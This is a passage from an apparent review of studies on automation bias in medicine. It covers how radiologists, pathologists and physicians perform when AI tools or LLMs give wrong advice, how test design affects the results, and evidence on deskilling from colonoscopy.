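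Most of the effect was in the three least experienced radiologists, residents with a year or less of training in brain imaging. Without the tool, they were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without the tool. The tool's largest benefit to the residents was that they found all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the group was so small that this could be due to chance.

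Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the tool's marks first and showed them five correct examples beforehand, both of which probably increased reliance on the tool. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a patient can get an extra scan even when the tool hasn't misled the doctor.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) also found that inexperience made a difference, though its cases were written reports, not images. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a correct risk estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one, while advanced residents stayed at about 90%. These results need not conflict with Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that CAD hindered the strongest readers, because that study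 measured the overall effect of CAD, including its benefits. A strong reader can resist bad advice better than a weak one and still lose more overall, because good advice adds less to what the strong reader already finds.

### Cancers the tool does not mark

Researchers at the University of Nottingham carried out the closest modern counterpart to Alberdi's experiment. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool from the company Lunit. Cameras tracked their eyes. The tool marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that it got wrong:

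- 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly
- 14 cancers that it missed
- 14 healthy women with false marks
- 6 healthy women without marks

On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the tool. The same readers were tested both with and without the tool, so the drop cannot be explained by differences between two groups of readers, which might explain the drop in Alberdi's study.

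False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. When the tool wrongly marked a healthy woman, readers correctly cleared her more often than they did unaided (39% against 21%). The tool's scores may explain this, since a low score could reassure readers that an area was probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area for recall when reading alone, but only two did with the tool.

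Alternatively, the readers may have recalled fewer women overall in the second round. This would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the tool's errors had no effect of their own. Alberdi's readers with CAD showed the same combination. The six-week gap makes it less likely that readers remembered individual cases, but every reader used the tool in the second round, so the design cannot separate the tool's effect from that of a second reading.

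The eye-tracking results suggest that the tool had some effect. When it had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided. On mammograms of healthy women that the tool had falsely marked, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze changed only when the tool was wrong. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, which was Alberdi's second explanation.

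RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study from the Netherlands in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time on areas containing real lesions. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they spent less time on the rest of the breast. This did not seem to harm their reading in the study, and it saves effort when the tool marks the right area, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

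### Pathology trials

Recent experiments with pathologists using AI have been larger and had more realistic error rates. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PulmoFoundation, a model they had trained on images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, in random order and four weeks apart. The cases covered four tasks, such as telling benign from malignant tissue during an operation. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the model to 91.7% with it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4.

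The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). These readings came from 15 cases, since all eight pathologists read every case. In 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. This is weak evidence of overreliance, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it. By comparison, 477 readings across the whole trial went from wrong without the model to right with it.

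Those 12 readings are 0.2% of the total, but the model could cause this kind of harm only when it was wrong and the pathologist would have been right alone. In the 120 readings where pathologists saw a wrong prediction, they were right in 26 and gave a different wrong diagnosis in one, so at most 39 could have been right without the model. Pathologists gave up at least 12 of those right answers, or 31%. In the dermatology study of CORA, physicians gave up 35% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. PulmoFoundation did little harm overall mainly because it was seldom wrong, and less because pathologists caught its mistakes.

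Always accepting the displayed prediction would have given 97.7% accuracy, six percentage points more than the pathologists achieved with the model. On these cases, they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct predictions than by accepting wrong ones. The model also increased agreement among them, raising Fleiss' kappa (on which 1 is perfect agreement) from 0.55 to 0.76. On the 15 cases that the model misread, most of the pathologists' diagnoses matched its mistake.

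*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial on 115 throat biopsies. Eight pathologists classified each one as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal tissue that can become cancer), or invasive cancer. With the AI model, their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. Each pathologist read 39 invasive cancers, so together they missed the cancer in about 54 of 312 readings without the model and 35 with it.

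The model missed six of the cancers. Pathologists read these slides 48 times in total, and still found the cancer in 29 readings. In five of the 19 readings where they missed it, the same pathologist had found it when working alone. The model had shown a low confidence score on all six slides, and the researchers had explained the score in a tutorial and a written guide. Less experienced pathologists followed some of the wrong predictions anyway, including ones that classified an invasive cancer as low-grade or normal. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning for low-confidence predictions but did not test one.

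In some pathology tasks the answer is a number, so a pathologist can move partway toward the AI's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates the experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one after inaccurate advice. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Equal weights are sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good, so the weighting alone is not evidence of overreliance.

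The experts had limited time for half of the patches. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. In the false-confirmation experiment that Mentzou and colleagues describe, time pressure weakened the effect of AI advice, so the two results together do not support a simple rule that time pressure increases overreliance.

### How test conditions affect the results

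The experiments differ widely in how often the tool was wrong.

| Experiment | Wrong output | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 20 of 30 cancers | Real errors, selected on purpose |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | Planted |
| AuntMinnieEurope (Pesapane's experiment) | 30% of ratings | Planted |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 scans | Real errors, selected on purpose |
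| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases | Real errors, selected on purpose |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 6 of 39 invasive cancers | Real errors in a general test set |
| Guo and colleagues | 15 of 658 cases | Real errors |

If researchers make the tool wrong much more often than it is in practice, the average result exaggerates the cost of using it. One can adjust for this with a simple calculation. Let s be the share of cancers that the tool flags. Let g be the extra share of flagged cancers that readers find with the tool, and l the share of unflagged cancers that they lose. The tool increases the total number of cancers found only if

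s × g > (1 − s) × l

In the Nottingham study, l was 32 percentage points and the tool flagged 26 of 40 cancers (65%), so readers would need to gain more than 17 points on the flagged cancers to find more cancers overall with the tool than without it. With the same l, they would need to gain more than eight points if the tool flagged 80% of cancers, and less than four would be enough if it flagged 90%. In the earlier example of 10,000 women with 60 cancers, a tool with 80% sensitivity misses 12. A reader who finds 71% of those without the tool but 39% with it loses about four cancers, and would have to find at least four more among the 48 flagged ones to make up for it.

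The calculation assumes that readers lose the same share of unflagged cancers in practice as in the experiment, but the real share could be higher or lower. Frequent errors give readers more chances to notice that a tool is unreliable, so an experiment with many errors may understate how much readers trust a tool that is almost always right. Some of Alberdi's readers did not notice the extra errors, but they had used the software before, whereas the Nottingham readers had little experience with AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers accustomed to a good tool might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

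Experiments that plant errors in a tool's output probably overstate the harm a real error does. Real errors tend to fall on hard cases that the reader might have got wrong anyway. At least 81 of PulmoFoundation's 120 wrong predictions came in readings where the pathologist was also wrong unaided, and Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD missed most of the cancers that were difficult for people. A researcher who changes ratings without regard to difficulty will also make the tool wrong on easy cases, which readers are more likely to get right unaided. The overstatement might be smaller if readers spot the tool's mistakes more easily on easy cases.

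Test sets also contain far more disease than routine screening does. Two-thirds of the Nottingham cases were cancers, whereas about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have the disease. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. In routine screening, readers may therefore miss more of the cancers that a tool leaves unmarked than they would in an experiment. They also have better reason to trust the tool when it marks nothing, since nearly every woman without a mark is cancer-free.

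Experiments with many cancers probably overstate how often readers act on false marks and understate how often they miss unmarked cancers. Readers who expect half the cases to be cancer have good reason to take a mark seriously, but in routine screening most marks are false and readers learn to dismiss them. A Swedish trial of about 55,000 women, in which the Lunit tool acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists, supports this. Clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, according to the trade site DOTmed.

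The effect of readers knowing they are in a test is harder to judge. They may concentrate more than they would at the end of a long list of cases, which would reduce overreliance. But because no patient depends on the answer, they may accept a suggestion that they would check in the clinic. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which readers' accuracy in a test was only weakly related to their accuracy in practice.

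Readers also disagree with themselves. In the original CAD trial, about 28% of readers' decisions on whether to recall a woman differed between their two readings of the same case. The tool may have caused some of these changes, but readers would have changed their minds about some cases without it. In the PulmoFoundation trial, 20 of the 32 changes from right to wrong did not meet the researchers' definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Rosbach and colleagues' figure of 7% probably includes some ordinary inconsistency too, and a second unaided reading would have shown how much.

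Making errors common lets researchers study them with fewer cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that most trials are large enough to detect a benefit, but few are large enough to detect harm. Guo and colleagues' model, PulmoFoundation, made 15 errors in 658 cases, while the Nottingham researchers got 28 errors from 60 cases by choosing which cases to include. At PulmoFoundation's error rate, a trial would need more than 1,200 cases to produce 28 errors, and every reader would have to review all of them twice.

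## What happens when decision support gives wrong advice

Advice about a whole case is harder to check than a mark on a mammogram, which a radiologist can look at again. The evidence may be spread across the patient's history, blood tests and X-ray, and some of it may be missing until someone orders another test. Most researchers study the effect of such advice, whether it is a risk score or text from an LLM, using vignettes, which are short written cases with a known diagnosis.

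### Computer advice before LLMs

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research from several fields, focusing on healthcare, to find out how often automation misleads people (*Automation bias*, 2011). Most studies showed that clinical decision support improved performance overall, but they warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. An average gain can hide such errors, as it did in the PulmoFoundation pathology trial. Goddard wrote in a doctoral thesis on prescribing software, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), that relatively little was known about the specific effect of inaccurate output.

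*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, describes an example from cardiology. Software that reads heart tracings sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in patients who don't have it. In one study, clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that as software becomes more accurate, clinicians become less able to catch its remaining errors. It also cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after opening the information that contradicted it, so getting clinicians to consult a reference may not be enough.

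### Biased predictions for patients with breathing failure

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) is the largest experiment on wrong predictions. The participants were 457 hospitalist physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They were given vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep the blood gases at safe levels. Using the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, they judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

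According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the predictions were systematically biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction instead of at random. About half of the clinicians also saw visual explanations, which highlighted areas of the chest X-ray. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* gives these results:

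| Help from the model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% |
| Standard predictions with explanations | 77.5% |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% |

When the AI's predictions were biased, explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy only slightly above 61.7%. The explanations often highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but few clinicians seem to have taken this as a warning. Clinicians also chose the right treatment less often with biased predictions, 55.1% of the time compared with 70.3% without AI.

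The clinicians also worked without AI, so the experiment can distinguish harm from lost benefit. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and standard ones raised it by 2.9, so average accuracy would fall below the unaided level if more than about one in five predictions were biased. Explanations increased the gain from standard predictions to 4.4 points, which raises that threshold to more than one in four. Explanations therefore made the model more useful on average but did little for the patients it was biased against, which a hospital could miss if it measured only average accuracy.

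### Flawed ChatGPT advice for trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in 2026, reports a similar experiment with an LLM. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

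Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional references and consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case. One group could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should have been able to identify them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, NEJM Clinician reports.

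For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Three physicians graded the responses without knowing which group each came from.

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
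| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they are not simple subtractions. The two rows also measure much the same thing, because the registered scoring scheme gave 18 points for the best top diagnosis and only one for each correct finding. An earlier version of the plan, *Trust or Verify* (2025), gave two points for that diagnosis.

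These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap is twice as large on the three cases where one group had flawed advice. The unadjusted gap in the reasoning score would then be about 23 points on those cases instead of 11.6, and physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 62% on them. If the advice affected only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, the gap among them would be about 33 points. But the planted errors might have made physicians distrust the sound recommendations too, in which case some of the gap comes from the other three cases.

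Scores also varied more with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7). Some physicians probably rejected the advice and kept nearly all their points while others accepted the wrong diagnosis and lost most of theirs, rather than every answer getting slightly worse.

The comparison group received sound advice rather than none, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of flawed advice with the missed benefit of sound advice, as it does in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. The trial did not measure how participants would have scored on the flawed-advice cases without any advice, so the share of the gap due to harm is unknown. The table divides the estimated 23-point gap under three assumptions.

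| Assumed score without advice | Benefit of sound advice | Harm from flawed advice |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 2 points | 21 points |
| 73% | 12 points | 11 points |
| 62% | 23 points | 0 points |

Other trials don't show which row is closest. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which access to an LLM raised the median score by only two points, but other groups have gained far more. So the 14-point figure is good evidence that flawed advice is much worse than sound advice, but it only weakly supports the claim that flawed advice is worse than none.

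The right comparison also depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know how its doctors perform without one. If an update makes a hospital's good tool worse, the relevant comparison is with sound advice, and the full gap is a fair measure of what its patients lose.

Jabbour and colleagues report evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

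### Medical students using chatbots

Students know less than physicians, so they have more to gain from good advice but are less able to recognise bad advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students, most in about their eighth semester, diagnosed written cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

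In one case, the patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. None of the students working without the LLM made it their top diagnosis, but 85.3% of those with the LLM did. Most of the second group must have accepted an answer they would not have reached alone. That answer was correct, but a student who can't produce a diagnosis may also struggle to tell whether a suggested one is wrong.

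In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case. They ranked them again after consulting a chatbot whose answers could help or mislead them. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done worst at first gained the most. This was partly to be expected, because they had the most room to improve and some had probably been unlucky on their first attempt.

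Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, since anyone who changes an answer after reading advice has reason to call it influential. The fall in accuracy among 26 students is better evidence, although some of them might have changed their ranking for the worse without a chatbot.

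### When patients' outcomes contradict the tool

In the experiments so far, clinicians had to decide without learning whether earlier advice had been right. In practice, they can follow their patients and may notice over time that a tool is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians do notice, using two experiments with 223 participants in total. They recruited self-described physicians online and did not independently verify their profession. The experiments were about treatment, but the physicians had to notice a wrong classification, as with a diagnostic tool.

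Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, the drug's effect was the same in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless and 70% recovered either way. At the end, physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the percentage who recovered with the drug minus the percentage who recovered without it.

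| | Experiment 1 (drug works) | Experiment 2 (drug is useless) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels and afterwards still believed the drug worked better in the group the AI had favoured. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same mistakes when given wrong labels without any mention of AI.

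In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment decisions helped make the AI's wrong labels appear correct. About 44% of the "less sensitive" patients went without a drug that would have raised their chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. As a result, about 48% of this group would recover, compared with about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group, who were treated more often. A physician who compared these two recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare only patients who had received the same treatment.

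The physicians may also have judged the drug mainly by the patients who took it. About 70% of treated patients recovered, and the physicians' ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments. This would explain why a useless drug scored almost as well as an effective one. Physicians in the second experiment left an average of only six or seven patients in that group untreated, so they had little to compare with. But small samples alone can't explain why the average ratings for the two labels differed by about 20 points, because they would make some physicians' ratings too high and others' too low.

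At the start, the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. But uncertainty is a better reason for relying on the labels for the first few patients than for the ratings physicians gave after 60 patients. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely, so asking clinicians how much they trust a tool may not identify those most at risk of overrelying on it.

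A doctor would get more information from a real patient than from a label, but often the doctor learns the outcome only weeks later, or a different doctor learns it instead. The physicians in the experiment got immediate and complete feedback on every decision and still did not correct the AI's mistake.

### Whether prose persuades more than a mark or a score

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of fluent language, so the closest evidence is an experiment comparing kinds of written advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw answers from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons,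 or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | First-choice diagnosis correct (GPT-4) | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Radiologists were about as likely to answer incorrectly when the advice came with detailed reasoning as when it came with almost none, which counts against the idea that more fluent prose is always more persuasive. The list of alternatives misled them more often, although it was only slightly longer than the step-by-step reasoning. Such a list may give the impression that somebody has already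 considered the other possibilities.

GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always on the same ones. The list may have been wrong on cases where its first answer was especially tempting, so some radiologists would have made the same mistake without it. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain for a similar reason. It remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right, but disappeared when the researchers compared only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

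In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 28 physicians a language model's list of ten possible diagnoses, followed by its reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved overall. But when the list did not contain the right disease, physicians often failed to improve or did worse than before, even though they could see the model's reasoning.

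Prose and images can only be compared across separate studies. The table shows estimates of the share of correct answers clinicians lost when a tool was wrong. For example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% counts as a loss of a quarter.

| Study | Form of the advice | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nottingham mammography study | Marks on an image, with scores | 45% |
| PulmoFoundation pathology trial | A predicted diagnosis for a tissue image | At least 31% |
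| Jabbour and colleagues | A model's predictions | 15% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Prose with citations | 35% |
| Lahore trial | Prose | About 32% |

The figures for prose are within the range for images. The 32% is an estimate for the top diagnosis on the three flawed cases. It probably overstates the loss compared with working alone, because the baseline is physicians who received sound advice. The figures for the Nottingham, Jabbour and Lahore studies are differences between averages, while those for the other two come from tracking individual answers, and the cases also differed in difficulty. These differences could hide a moderate effect of prose, but the studies show no sign of a large one.

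The content of an LLM's written advice may matter more than its being in prose. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians resisted a wrong answer far less often when its citations seemed to support it. LLMs can therefore mislead physicians in at least one way that CAD cannot, because a mark on an image has no citations.

### Whether training protects

Clinical knowledge seems to help. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations were much less persuasive to people with more clinical training, but still had some effect on them. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern with experience in mammography.

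The case for training in AI is weaker. In the Lahore trial, physicians with 20 hours of training were still susceptible to wrong advice. But every participant had the training, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The study by Hayden and colleagues has the same limitation, because all their students were given the introductory lecture. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that earlier attempts to reduce the bias, including teaching people about it and letting them experience failures, had little success. A follow-up to the Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead tested a prompt during the task with 72 trained physicians.

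Doctors given general advice to be critical can identify a wrong recommendation only if they know something about the disease or can check the recommendation. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments could not use their medical knowledge because the disease was invented, and they made the same mistakes as members of the public.

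## Whether clinicians lose skills, or never gain them

A clinician who can't make a diagnosis alone is unlikely to notice when a tool gets it wrong. The experiments so far measured how people respond to advice on a particular case, so they can't show how months or years of working with a tool affect a clinician's own ability.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People often use "deskilling" for three different problems. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, a news report on a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, separates them:

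- Deskilling: a clinician loses a skill.
- Never-skilling: a trainee fails to develop the skill in the first place.
- Mis-skilling: a trainee picks up the tool's errors and repeats them.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, attributes deskilling to disuse. Each decision to let the tool do the work may be reasonable, but together these decisions erode the skill. To show this, researchers would have to test clinicians working without the tool, once before they start using it and again after a period of use. They would also need a similar group who never used it, because performance can change for other reasons.

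A before-and-after test cannot reveal never-skilling, because trainees usually improve even when they learn less than they could have. To detect it, researchers would need to assign trainees at random to learn with or without the AI tool and then test all of them without it. Natali (2025), a review of AI's effects on medical expertise, uses the term "upskilling inhibition" for reduced opportunities to acquire skills.

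Mis-skilling might not change a clinician's average score. The aneurysm tool that Kim and colleagues tested sometimes marked harmless loops in vessels as aneurysms. A resident who learned from that tool might start to make the same mistake when reading alone. Evidence for this would be that residents who trained with the tool make unaided errors more like the tool's than residents who trained without it do. Vinas and colleagues found something close to such evidence, since physicians in their experiments still believed an AI's false classification after seeing 60 patients. But the disease was invented, and nobody tested the physicians on new patients without the labels.

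### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is a common measure of quality because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

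Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced CAD in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software marked possible growths on the live video and switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

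| Colonoscopies without the tool | Before its introduction | After its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of advanced adenomas, which are large or have features closer to cancer, did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, describes this pattern as hard to reconcile with real skill loss.

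The objection is weaker for the total number of adenomas, which fell by about 20%, roughly the same proportion as the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. The result for advanced adenomas is reassuring but imprecise. Endoscopists found only about 90 of them, so the rate could have risen or fallen by nearly half without the study detecting it. Less careful endoscopists would also probably miss small growths before large ones.

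### Other explanations for the fall

Anything else that changed at these centres around the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including examinations with the tool, up from 795 in the first. They may not have been busier overall, because the extra patients replaced screening patients. But the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

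The recorded differences between patients do not explain the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45%, up from 38%), which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Unrecorded differences might matter more, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers such differences a major concern in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. She also notes that the study lacked withdrawal times, which show how long an endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel while removing the scope.

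The fall was very uneven. The published counts give these rates for each centre:

| Centre | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The rate among the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the total decline. The fall among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that rates may have fallen most at the centres where they were highest because of regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it would explain the average fall only if the combined rate for the four centres had been high by chance in the first period.

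The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but used it less. In the second period they worked some days with the tool and some without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when the tool was off. In a letter on the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose that endoscopists start "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the tool was on. This habit could persist on days without the tool, even if the endoscopist could still search properly when reminded.

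The short window makes a change in habits more likely than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is a poor explanation for the fall, because such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. Their experience is also a reason to doubt that the tool eroded decades of skill in three months.

The detection rate in the 734 examinations done with the tool was 25.3%, which was higher than on days without the tool but no higher than the 28.4% before its introduction. In a randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If endoscopists had reduced their effort only on days without the tool, the rate on days with it should have been about 34%, or near 28.4% if the tool added nothing. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. A change in patients or a general loss of skill or attention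 would lower the rate on both kinds of day, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that trials may exaggerate the benefit of CAD if the endoscopists in them do worse than usual without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had already used such a tool. In their published response to letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating.

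### Studies that found no lasting decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period, from January 2021 to December 2023, at a single Japanese centre. The centre installed CAD in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 colonoscopies with CAD and 2,356 without.

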